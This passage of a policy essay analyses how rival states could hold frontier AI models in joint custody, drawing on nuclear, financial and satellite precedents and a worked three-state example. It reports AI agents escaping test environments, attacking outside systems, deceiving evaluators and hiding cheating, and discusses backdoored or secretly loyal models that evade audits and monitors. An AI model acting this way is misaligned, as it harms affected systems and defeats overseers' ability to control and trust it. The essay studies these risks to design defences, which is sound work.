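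A limit on training may still work if inspectors lose track of a marginal number of chips, since training a frontier model takes enormous computing power. Running a stolen copy takes much less. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, occupies a terabyte and can fit in the memory of a single server with eight large chips. If one server could run 50 copies at once, the 10,000 AI researchers that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine would need 200 servers, or 1,600 chips. If a country had bought a million chips and inspectors could account for 99 per cent of them, the missing 10,000 would be more than enough to run all of these researchers.

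Inspectors would do better to prevent copying. If a developer trains a model entirely on guarded chips, receipts can show every device that received the weights, and those devices can block any unencrypted release. Someone might still smuggle weights out in small pieces, hidden in the model's answers. Rinberg and colleagues found in 2025 that checking answers against what the model should have produced could slow such a leak more than 200-fold.

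No such record exists for a model that its developer trained on ordinary chips, which includes every frontier model in use today. The developer can hand over a copy, but its rival has to take its word that there are no others. To provide strong evidence against hidden copies, custody would therefore have to begin before training, when nobody knows how capable the model will be and the parties may see less need for custody.

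How much a hidden site matters also depends on how soon someone finds it. Petrie and colleagues built a simple model in which states stay in an agreement if cheating gives them at most a 75 per cent chance of winning the race, if racing carries at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and if they value dominance at no more than about one and a half times the existing balance of power. Counting defeat and catastrophe as zero, a rough version of the sum is

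0.75 × 0.90 × 1.5 ≈ 1.0

so a cheat would about break even. Slow detection raises the first number. The third is harder to defend, because a government that expected AI to make it overwhelmingly powerful might value dominance at much more than 1.5. At 3, the cheat's expected return would be about 2.0, and the inspectors would have to cut its chance of winning to about 37 per cent.

### Whether the chipmaker becomes the custodian

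All these guarantees rest on secrets installed in a factory. A manufacturer that kept copies of its chips' signing keys could forge attestations, and one that controlled the firmware, the basic code built into the chip, could release a version that ignored the rules. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, and a Taiwanese company makes them. A Chinese official might reasonably say that this arrangement replaces trust in an American AI company with trust in an American chip company subject to the same government.

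The most promising reply is to give each device two guarantee processors, one designed and made by each bloc to the same specification. All data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A secret weakness in one would then be useless without a matching weakness in the other. Countries outside both blocs could trust the device as long as they did not expect the blocs to collude. The flexHEG researchers think the extra processor might raise the cost of security from 5 per cent of the chip's cost to 10 per cent. A guarantee processor is much simpler than an AI chip, so a country that cannot make the most advanced chips could probably still make one.

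The two processors would need an enclosure both sides trusted, perhaps one bloc's box inside the other's. Either bloc could stop the machine by making its own processor disagree, so the owner would have to accept a foreign off-switch. That may suit a system both sides agreed to run jointly, but it would be hard to accept for a country whose hospitals and banks depend on the chips.

Two guards do not help if new AI chips are made without them. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a state able to make chips can gradually leave the agreement this way. The United States and its partners could do this sooner and on a larger scale than anyone else, so they would have more power over the arrangement than other members, whatever the voting rules were. But they would need time to build enough unguarded chips to matter. Having foreign inspectors in the factories, or seeing them suddenly told to leave,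 would give rivals some warning while guarded chips were still most of the world's supply.

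## Joint ownership: the Baruch Plan, Intelsat and an international AI project

Guarded chips would let rivals check on each other's AI systems. Rivals could instead own one system together, so that none had a separate one to misuse. The United States proposed something like this for nuclear energy in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs.

### An authority that would own the dangerous plants

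Bernard Baruch, a financier, represented the United States on the United Nations' new Atomic Energy Commission. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) proposed an international authority that would own or manage every nuclear activity dangerous to world security, including all plants that produced bomb material in dangerous quantities. The authority would license and inspect safer activities, such as research reactors, and only its own scientists would be allowed to study atomic explosives.

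Joint ownership would make inspection easier. Inspectors who visit a country's own uranium plant have to work out what the government intends to do with it. Under Baruch's plan, only the authority could lawfully run such a plant, so finding one run by anyone else would establish a breach without proof of motive, as in *Keech*.

The authority's plants would be worth seizing. Baruch thought a state that took one might build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, so he wanted to spread plants and stockpiles around the world. Most members of the commission later described the authority's ownership as a trust on behalf of all the states that signed, and agreed that the treaty itself should fix the locations of plants and stockpiles so that no seizure would give an aggressor a military advantage. A delay of 12 months would have given other states time to respond, whereas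 someone who seized a data centre with a working AI model might be able to use the model that day.

Baruch also insisted that no state could veto the punishment of a violator, although the UN Charter gave five great powers a veto over sanctions. The Soviet Union objected strongly. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) think the veto probably had no strategic value, because the only real sanction against a great power would have been the threat of war.

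### Who had to go first

The United States offered to stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones, but only once the control system was working. The authority would first survey the world's uranium, which would require the Soviet Union to let in foreign inspectors. The negotiators never settled the later stages in detail, but the order would have been roughly this.

| Stage | Soviet Union | United States | If the plan then collapsed |
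|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of uranium | Reveals its deposits and admits inspectors | Shares some scientific information | The United States has its bombs and new intelligence |
| Authority takes over dangerous plants | Gives up its own weapons programme | Hands over its plants in steps | The United States has its bombs and the most experience |
| Controls fully working | Stays under inspection | Gives up its bombs | Only the United States has built a bomb before |

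Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto" because the United States could have stopped partway through the plan and lost little. Baruch's plan would have abolished the veto that protected the Soviet Union but kept one that protected the United States.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect, and each state would punish violations under its own laws. The United States would have disarmed before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb. President Truman told Baruch that July that America should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure others could not arm. The United States had also sent most of its soldiers home, while the Soviet Union still had a large army in Europe.

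Iran and the United States had a similar problem in 1980, and Algeria solved it by holding the money in escrow. Escrow would have worked less well in 1946, because a third party could have held the bombs but not the knowledge of how to make more. Trading concessions in small steps might have helped. If the Americans had given up a tenth of their bombs for each tenth of Soviet territory opened to inspectors, neither side would have risked much at first. The final steps would still have been dangerous, since one uninspected region can hide a weapons plant and a few bombs can destroy several cities.

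The order of steps gave the Soviet Union enough reason to refuse, but Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan would have failed anyway. The United States and the Soviet Union had conflicting interests around the world and increasingly distrusted each other. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, describes how he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946. But the inspectors would have worked within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. Gromyko later wrote that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

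At the end of December, ten members of the commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council, so without Soviet support it had effectively failed. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

### A uranium store in Kazakhstan

International ownership of nuclear material works on a small scale. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, owns 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in the Kazakh city of Oskemen, enough to fuel a reactor that powers a large city for about three years. A country whose usual supplier cuts it off for political reasons can buy from this fuel bank at the market price. Countries therefore have less reason to build their own enrichment plants, which could also make material for bombs.

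Under the host agreement Kazakhstan signed in 2015, the IAEA owns the uranium and decides who may buy it. The agency's property is immune from confiscation, and Kazakhstan must let shipments in and out. A Kazakh company runs the storage facility under Kazakh safety and security rules. Because Kazakhstan is landlocked, the IAEA also made transit agreements with Russia and China.

The Bank for International Settlements had similar immunity in 1939, so the legal terms alone don't explain why this arrangement seems safe. Kazakhstan mines about two-fifths of the world's uranium and would gain very little by stealing another 90 tonnes. A thief would also have to enrich the material much further before it could fuel a bomb. The keeping condition is easy to satisfy when the gain from breach is so small, but the host of a frontier AI system would hold something far more valuable than anything it already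 had.

### Intelsat and the shrinking American share

In 1964 the United States and its allies agreed to own a satellite network together through a new body, Intelsat. The American government wanted to beat the Soviet Union to a worldwide system and to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T, which would mainly have served rich countries. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes Intelsat as a model for governing AI.

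Intelsat's members invested money, paid to use the satellites and shared the returns. Their votes depended on how much they used the system, which the founders first estimated from international telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1 per cent of the votes, and the rules kept its share from falling below 50.5 per cent as others joined. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5 points on top of the American votes. For some of these, the requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 points between them, so with their support the United States could then proceed without any European votes.

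COMSAT, a private American company, represented the United States in Intelsat and managed the network, so the largest owner ran the business. It hired other companies to build the satellites. The first was launched in 1965, and by 1969 the network covered every inhabited continent.

The allies accepted American control partly because the 1964 agreements were temporary. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 per cent however much the United States used the system, and ended COMSAT's management after a transition that lasted until 1979. Regional satellites and undersea cables later took much of Intelsat's business, and the end of the Cold War gave the United States less reason to support it. Its members privatised it in 2001.

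The United States kept its promise to renegotiate, but this was a fairly small sacrifice. Everyone had expected its technical lead to shrink, so it traded later influence for early control. As Forethought acknowledges, a country whose lead was growing might refuse that trade. Intelsat is also weak evidence about how to reassure a rival. The Soviet Union stayed outside and set up its own smaller network in 1971. The Soviets lost some prestige, but a telephone satellite could not disarm them, and both countries' armed forces had separate systems.

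### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

The philosopher William MacAskill applies this model to AI in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. MacAskill tentatively favours an international project to build it, though he expects many details of his proposal to be wrong.

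The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four supply essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan would not be a founder, which MacAskill hopes would make China more willing to join later. He leaves China out at first because he presumes the United States would not accept it. The project would hire one or more AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen.

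| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Reserve for all countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear for non-members |
| Later buyers, including companies | 23% | Countries only |

A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model and what principles to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. With nine founders, any four besides the United States could block a major decision. But the draft treaty attached to the proposal requires only two-thirds of the votes.

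That difference matters a great deal because the project would sell the last 23 per cent in stages. If only allocated shares count and the whole 10 per cent reserve carries votes, the United States has 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5 per cent, before any outsider buys in, and can make every major decision by itself. If the reserve carries no votes, the United States has 52 out of 67, or 78 per cent. Selling shares to companies would not dilute its share of the vote, because companies cannot vote. America's allies should therefore insist on the rule about founders' consent.

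They should also extend the list of major decisions. It covers deployment and the release of weights but does not mention using a model inside the project, for example to design the next one. OpenAI's safety committee has a similar gap in its powers.

The project would encrypt the weights, if technically feasible, and split the key so that six of the nine founders would have to agree to unlock them. Half the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and every founder's leader would have access to off-switches. MacAskill includes these measures mainly to stop the United States from taking over the data centres once AGI exists. They would have to work on machines inside American territory, where split keys and guarded chips are weakest.

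Members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than a set amount of computing. A country outside the project would be "in good standing" if it verifiably observed the same limit and did not attack members. It would receive some of the profits, restricted access to the models, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Non-members that did not meet these conditions would lose all AI-related trade.

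Like Intelsat's first agreements, the treaty would be temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. The power shift problem is severe here. The United States entered the 1969 Intelsat renegotiation expecting its lead to shrink, but when it came to negotiate these permanent terms, it might already have had AGI for five years and a majority of the votes on how to use it.

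### Buying shares, or building a third system

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2025 that existing company law might do better than a new treaty. In his open global investment model, private companies would develop AGI, and people and governments around the world would own their shares. Foreign states, including America's rivals, could each buy perhaps up to 20 per cent. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them, impose punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell.

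Bostrom proposes other safeguards besides the promise. Companies could keep data centres and legal rights abroad, where the host could not easily seize them. The data centres could also be set to stop running unless enough foreign countries kept renewing their approval. Above all, rich and influential Americans would own shares and oppose a seizure that threatened their wealth. Investors used that kind of influence against OpenAI's board in 2023.

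Owning shares need not bring much control. Bostrom's example includes ordinary shares with one vote each and special shares with 1,000 votes each. If a company had a billion ordinary shares and ten million special shares, the special shares would make up 1 per cent of the total but carry 91 per cent of the votes. The host could also freeze a rival's shares, as Europe froze Russia's reserves.

Bostrom concedes that a rival such as China might build its own AGI even if it owned a large stake in an American company and fully expected Washington to respect its property. Washington could still restrict what the company sold abroad. He argues that a chance to invest would at least make rivals somewhat less desperate than an American government monopoly would. That seems right, but if the American government disarmed a rival that owned 20 per cent of the company, the rival might struggle to collect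 its dividends.

Middle-sized powers could also build a system of their own. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, estimates that the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent. It argues that countries relying on American or Chinese models could lose access to them, while countries that avoid those models will fall behind.

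Their partnership would pool computing, data and researchers. Of the hundred most-cited researchers in machine learning, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The plan's projected cost for a leading cluster of AI chips in 2028 is about $21 billion, a lot for one middle-sized country but manageable for ten. The founding members would decide later whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish them, so it is still undecided who would control the weights.

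The partnership would also need American-designed chips, at least at first, so Washington could slow it down. If the partnership succeeded, its members would depend less on American AI, which would make them better independent hosts for chips held in escrow. But they would also be competitors with their own reasons to misuse those chips.

### What China would get

China is the most important rival for all these plans because it could probably continue alone. MacAskill's proposal would divide half of the 10 per cent reserve equally among countries and the other half by population. With about 17 per cent of the world's people, China would receive roughly 0.9 per cent of the equity as a non-member.

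| Arrangement | China's financial share | China's say | Protection against misuse | What China gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's project, as a non-member | About 0.9% | None clearly promised | A promise to respect its sovereignty | Unapproved frontier training |
| MacAskill's project, as a later member | Whatever it buys of the 23% | Some votes, but no founder's share of the key | The promise, plus its votes | Unapproved frontier training, and its investment |
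| Open global investment | Perhaps up to 20% of a company | Depends on the class of share | Property law, perhaps a shutdown key | The price of the shares |
| Middle-power partnership | None | None | None, though it could buy from a third supplier | Nothing |

Even if China bought the entire 23 per cent, it could not block a major decision alone, because that takes more than a third of the votes. It would rely mostly on a promise from states that had just gained a large advantage over it. Ukraine received a similar promise in 1994. The members could also withdraw China's benefits by deciding that it was not in good standing.

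The order of steps is worse for China than the Baruch Plan's was for the Soviet Union. China would stop training frontier models and let others verify that it had stopped, while the project went on building more powerful ones. Baruch at least promised that the Americans would give up their bombs in a final stage. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) proposes a similar American-led partnership, which would seek agreements with adversaries in its last phase, after absorbing the remaining projects. A Chinese government with a competitive AI industry would have little reason to wait for that phase. It might accept the arrangement if it had fallen so far behind that refusing would leave it with no influence, but by then the members would have less reason to offer it good terms.

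### Ending the race or creating a prize

The best argument for a single project is that, with no close competitor, it could pause for as long as its members thought necessary. If two developers are three months apart, the leader can spend at most three months on extra safety work before it loses its lead. MacAskill thinks that even a pause of a few months could be hugely valuable while AI is rapidly improving itself, and he would accept reaching AGI sooner in return for being able to pause then. A single project would also have fewer sites to protect from thieves. It would provide these benefits only if countries outside it stopped their own development, which would require the inspections that China might refuse.

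The objection is that nobody could resist a project with no competitor. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that the first project to go beyond AGI might quickly automate nearly the whole economy, disarm every other military power and stop anyone else from catching up. If the host state or a group of insiders captured the project, they would gain all of that power. MacAskill recognises the danger, but replies that a coalition of democracies is less likely than a single country to become a dictatorship, because its members fear one another and will demand checks.

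Some invented figures help to show what the disagreement depends on. Suppose that any project has a 5 per cent chance of capture. With four independent projects, the chance that someone captures at least one is

1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5 per cent

compared with 5 per cent for a single project. If the four are about equally capable, the other three can probably contain the one that falls, and having several is safer despite the higher figure. If one of them is far ahead, the other three offer little protection and have only added pressure to hurry. So the case for merging is strongest when one developer is about to leave the rest behind, and that developer then has the least reason to share.

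## Comparing the cases and testing one custody arrangement

In the table, "holder" means whoever had physical or practical control of the asset, which was not always the party the law named.

| Case | Holder | Who could take or misuse it | Restraint | How others would see a breach | Remedy | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lease in *Keech* | A trustee | The trustee | Strict loyalty rule | The lease was in his name | Court order to give up lease and profits | He lost both |
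| South West Africa | South Africa | South Africa | Duty to report to the League | Yearly reports, until they stopped | Court opinions, refusal of recognition | South Africa stayed until 1990 |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Executives and staff | The same people, with investors | A board able to dismiss the chief executive | The directors' own observation | Dismissal | Reversed within five days |
| Claude at the Pentagon | The Pentagon | The US government | Two limits in a contract | Probably only through a whistleblower | Lawsuits | The government cut Anthropic off, and the courts disagreed |
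| Federal Reserve | Its governors | The president | Removal only for cause | Public interest rates and inflation | Court orders, investors' reactions | Lisa Cook was still voting after 15 months |
| Czechoslovak gold, 1939 | BIS | Germany, through captive directors | Treaty immunity | The German army was in Prague | Claims after the war | 23.1 tonnes went to Germany |
| Russian reserves | Euroclear | The EU and Belgium | Fear of lawsuits and nervous lenders | EU regulations are public | Lawsuits, retaliation in Russia | Assets frozen, income spent, principal intact |
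| Iranian money, 1981 | Bank of England, for Algeria's central bank | Britain or the United States | Release only on Algeria's certificate | 52 named hostages | Refund on 72 hours' notice | Both sides kept the bargain |
| Thor missiles | British crews and American officers | Either, by getting round the other's key | Two keys | Officers worked side by side | Refusing to turn a key | Nobody fired one in war |
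| Missiles in Ukraine | Increasingly Ukraine | Ukraine | Launch codes in Moscow | Missile troops changed allegiance | Threats of isolation and force | Ukraine gave them up, and Russia later invaded |
| Internet root key | ICANN | The US government | Safes, cards, outside witnesses | Anyone can check a signature | Operators stop trusting the key | It still works as intended |
| Uranium in Kazakhstan | IAEA | Kazakhstan | Immunity, and little to gain | Inspectors can measure the stock | Claims under the host agreement | Undisturbed |
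| Intelsat | COMSAT, for the members | The United States | Other members' votes, temporary terms | Members saw how the network ran | Renegotiation | The American vote fell to 40 per cent at most |

Control usually went to whoever the people nearest the asset obeyed. Lisa Cook and Martín Redrado both had court orders, but the Fed's staff let Cook in and Argentine police kept Redrado out. OpenAI's directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but most employees opposed them.

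One-time exchanges worked better than open-ended obligations. Iran released the hostages and received its money, but it stopped refilling the security account after about a decade. Russia kept its promise to Ukraine for less than twenty years. Parties often kept legal title after losing control, which eventually helped Namibia and the owners of the Czechoslovak gold. Legal title would help the owner of an AI model much less, because the model would be obsolete by the time a court returned it.

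Restraints held best where a thief had little to gain, as in Kazakhstan, or where many outsiders could react, as with Euroclear. The Fed is a partial exception, since a president can gain a good deal from low interest rates, yet the attempt to remove Cook has so far failed. Under the same treaty, the BIS moved the Czechoslovak gold in 1939 but refused to move the Baltic gold in 1940, so the officials' judgement mattered as well as the rules.

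These are well-documented cases rather than a random sample, and the nuclear keys were never tested in the war they were meant for. Custody was also mostly easier in these cases than it would be for AI. Nobody could secretly copy gold or a missile. A thief could copy the internet's root key, but ICANN could then replace it, whereas replacing an AI model would leave a stolen copy usable.

### An illustration with three states

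The following example uses invented states and terms. State A has trained a frontier system. State B is somewhat behind and could sabotage A's data centres. Both agree that the system will run only in state C, a smaller country that trades with both and has no frontier AI industry.

| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Split key | A, B and a custodian each hold one piece, and decrypting the weights takes all three |
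| Permitted uses | Medical research and repairing flaws in civilian software; any other use needs A's and B's consent |
| Reports | Guarded chips tell A and B which model ran, on which machines and for how long |
| Licence | The chips stop after 30 days unless A, B and the custodian all renew |
| Deposits | A and B each keep AI chips in countries that neither controls, and lose them if a neutral panel finds a breach |
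| Expiry | The terms end after two years unless A and B both renew; the deposits stay for two more years |

The system stays at one site. In the American-led partnership that Belfield proposes, licensed bodies in each member state could receive the weights. This would make the system faster to use but give inspectors more copies to guard.

### State C seizes the site

If C's soldiers take over the data centre, the split key still protects the stored weights. A and B can also refuse to renew the licence, which stops the chips within 30 days. Until then, C may be able to send its own requests to a system that is already running. A one-day licence would shorten that period but would also shut the system down whenever a renewal arrived a day late.

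The locks cannot stop C's engineers from working on the chips for as long as they like. The closest precedent is Ukraine's missiles, where Moscow's codes might have held for six to 18 months. A delay is more useful here, because a model that C unlocks after 18 months would be well behind the newest ones. The model could still be dangerous, though, and C would also see in detail how A builds its systems.

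A or B might also gain power over the site without invading. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, notes that the host state, the operator's home state and the users' states can all claim jurisdiction over one data centre. If a company from A ran the site, A's courts could give that company orders. The custodian should therefore run the machines itself or hire an operator with no parent company in A or B.

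### The custodian's staff collude

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI removes an old obstacle to seizing power, the need for soldiers and officials who might refuse to take part. If AI systems could do their work, a few people with sole access to the best systems might need hardly anyone else. The custodian's staff would be among the few people with such access.

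In this arrangement they hold only one piece of the key, so they cannot decrypt the weights alone or with A's help. But they operate the machines during approved sessions, so they could secretly submit a request of their own, and the chips would still accurately report that the approved model had run for the approved time.

The remedy is to put engineers from A and B in the control room and require one from each to approve every batch of requests. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, also recommend strict access controls, logs that nobody can alter and programmes to detect disloyal employees. A single foreign officer on each shift would give a state only a weak veto, as at the Thor bases, so A and B should each send several.

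Collusion between the staff and C would be harder to stop, because the staff know how the locks work and C's police could keep everyone else out while the staff tried to open them.

The custodian may also use AI to watch its staff and machines. This creates a new way for guards to collude, because copies of the same AI guard would share any hidden flaw. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites a 2026 experiment in which 32 poisoned training examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety filter. A and B should each supply their own monitor, and either monitor should be able to raise an alarm.

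### State A keeps a secret copy

A had readable weights before custody began. If it kept a copy, it could run the system elsewhere while the key, the licence and the chips in C all kept working normally. Only inspections and the threat of losing the deposit could discourage this.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the inspectors' work into watching declared chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They conclude that the search for hidden chips will fail first as the computing needed for a violation falls. Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A site with 100 H100s draws about 100 kilowatts, which is normal for a mid-sized business with refrigeration or round-the-clock operations, and the United States alone has millions of such businesses.

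At roughly a kilowatt per chip, the 1,600 chips that could run 10,000 AI researchers would need 1.6 megawatts, well below what satellites can reliably find. The problem gets worse over time because chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). After three years, a site using the same power could do about four times as much work.

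Sales records help more than satellites. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't always reveal which building it is in, and hundreds of thousands of the remaining chips, perhaps millions, have no known owner. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began, and any still hidden would gradually become obsolete. A secret copy would therefore be less useful after several years, but B would worry most about the first two.

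The best evidence for pessimism is that Anthropic could not observe the Pentagon's copy of Claude, even though everybody knew it existed. A whistleblower is probably B's best chance of discovering a secret copy. The agreement should offer whistleblowers money and a safe place to live, and the neutral panel should accept their evidence.

### State B blocks every use

B may be content for the system to sit idle. It can refuse to renew the licence each month, citing doubts about safety that A cannot easily show are insincere.

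The agreement can limit this without abolishing B's veto. B's monthly signature could cover all the permitted uses together, so that B could not approve only those that helped it. If B refused to sign for 60 days and the neutral panel found no good reason, A could leave and B would lose part of its deposit. Intelsat had a milder version of this rule: some decisions needed fewer votes after 60 days of deadlock. B would keep an unlimited veto over copying the weights, retraining the system and adding new uses.

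These terms cannot make B cooperate. They only allow A to leave, and A would then presumably train another system, while B would consider sabotage again. Whether A joins at all depends on how likely it thinks a deadlock is. Suppose, in invented units, that the shared system is worth 20 to A when it runs and nothing when it does not, that the deposit costs A 4, and that A expects 8 from going ahead alone. If *b* is the chance that B blocks everything, A joins when

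20(1 − *b*) − 4 ≥ 8

or when *b* is at most 40 per cent. If A expected 17 from going ahead alone, it would refuse even if B were certain to cooperate.

### The system secretly serves A

A could hand over the system honestly and still have trained it to favour A. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* defines a secretly loyal model as one that someone has deliberately made to advance a particular actor's interests without telling its users or auditors. Such a model might repair B's software but leave in a flaw that A knew about. Banerjee and Aarne call this subversion. They distinguish it from sabotage, which makes a model perform badly and is easier to notice. They think current models lack the intelligence and awareness to scheme for an undisclosed actor in all kinds of situations, but that models may soon be able to. Simpler backdoors triggered by a particular phrase already work.

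Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested whether auditors could detect a model's secret loyalty by questioning it. They trained three small models to encourage violence or sabotage on behalf of one politician, but only when a user already held extreme views that would help him. The models did so in about 70 per cent of the conversations designed to trigger this behaviour, and in at most 2.5 per cent of similar conversations without the trigger.

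The researchers then tried five ways of questioning the models. None exposed a model's loyalty when the auditor did not know which politician it favoured, even if the auditor knew what triggered the loyalty. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the best method exposed the loyalty in 17 per cent of attempts.

B has an advantage over most auditors because it already suspects A. Even a 10 per cent success rate could be useful if B could ask thousands of questions. But the rate fell to 3 per cent or less when the researchers mixed more harmless data into the training. A would also probably train its system to withstand the questions B was likely to ask. Frontier models are much larger than the ones in this experiment, which may make a hidden loyalty easier or harder to find.

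B could test its auditors before relying on them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) presents 56 models with hidden behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties, that the models do not admit to when asked. If B's auditors missed most of the loyalties in a set like this, B would have little reason to trust their verdict on A's system.

Checking the training data worked better in Lamerton and Roger's experiment. An AI monitor picked out poisoned examples even when they were a small part of the data, although it made more mistakes as their share fell. In some experiments, traits have passed to a model through data that looked harmless, so a clean check would not prove that a system was loyal to no one.

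B could also judge results instead of intentions, as the court did in *Keech*. To do this, B would give the system pairs of tasks that differ only in whether A or B would benefit, then compare the quality of the work. The list of permitted uses helps by keeping the system away from military planning, where a hidden bias would do the most damage. None of these measures would detect a loyalty that stayed dormant until a war.

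### The system acts outside its limits

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. No historical custodian had to deal with an asset that could do this.

Anthropic described four incidents in which a Claude model had internet access during a cybersecurity exercise because of an outside partner's mistake, although its instructions said it had none. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious program into a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic at first regarded the incidents mainly as operational failures. It later concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It found no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond the assigned exercise.

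The OpenAI incident in July was larger. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that thousands of AI agents got out of their test environment and hundreds took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. 吴 (2026), in *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练*, reports that the agents also deceived evaluators and tried to cover up their cheating.

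OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and introduced stricter rules. Under OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff were expected to pause any activity that set off a top-priority alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. On 20 September another model found a way to reach a public chatbot. Monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for about two and a half more hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). OpenAI then paused training again.

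In the illustration, isolation from the internet would be the first defence and the monitors the second. The deposits would do little, because neither state would have chosen the breach. A 30-day licence is far too slow, so the agreement must also let A, B or the custodian stop the system at once without the others' consent. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that by November OpenAI could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The September failure is a good reason to test such a switch every week.

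An emergency stop gives B another way to block every use. The panel could restart the system after, say, three days if it found no danger, but that would overrule the party that was most worried.

Monitors can also fail. Anthropic found that one of its newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the exercise as a simulation. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, would have caught it. B's monitors should therefore judge the system by its actions and give little weight to its explanations. Monitoring is also expensive. OpenAI estimated that it added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covered.

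Isolation gets harder once the system has real work to do, because its repairs to civilian software have to be sent to somebody. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions with it. Engineers in C could check the repairs and take them outside by hand, but this would be slow, and they could still miss a harmful one. If the system sent a copy of its weights outside, a switch in C could not stop that copy.

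### The uncertainty that decides the result

The keeping condition decides whether A has reason to make a secret copy. Suppose that a secret copy is worth 60 to A, that losing the deposit and facing other countries' reactions would cost it 100, and that the penalty has a 90 per cent chance of lasting. The chance of detection then has to be at least

60 ÷ (0.9 × 100) = 67 per cent.

If inspectors have only a 30 per cent chance of finding the copy, the expected penalty is 27 and A gains by cheating. A penalty of about 222 would deter A again. But if the system improved until a copy was worth 180, the original penalty would not deter A even if detection were certain.

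B's decision depends on all the ways it could be harmed. As in the first worked example, let custody be worth 10 to B, a breach cost it 100, and its best alternative, racing, be worth 0. B therefore accepts a total chance of breach of up to 10 per cent over the two years. Suppose B's best guesses are 1 per cent each for a successful seizure and for collusion, and 2 per cent each for a secret copy, a harmful hidden loyalty and a serious escape. If these are independent, the chance of at least one is

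1 − (0.99² × 0.98³) = 7.8 per cent

and custody is worth about 2.2 to B, so it accepts. The next table changes one guess at a time. It leaves out B's own refusal to allow any use, which does not harm B.

| Event | Lower and higher guess | Value to B at the lower guess | Value to B at the higher guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| C seizes the site and gets a usable system | 0.5% to 2% | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| The staff collude successfully | 0.5% to 2% | 2.7 | 1.3 |
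| A uses a secret copy | 1% to 40% | 3.2 | −33.5 |
| A hidden loyalty does serious harm | 1% to 4% | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| The system escapes and does serious harm | 1% to 4% | 3.2 | 0.4 |

Within these ranges, only the chance of a secret copy can change B's answer by itself. Its range is wide because A's incentives reverse when the chance of detection falls below 67 per cent, and B has no good way to tell whether its inspectors meet that threshold. The other ranges are also guesses. Someone who took the 2026 incidents as a sign of worse to come might put the chance of a serious escape at 10 per cent, which would be enough to make B refuse. If the other four events were all at their higher guesses, B would refuse even if the chance of a secret copy were 1 per cent.

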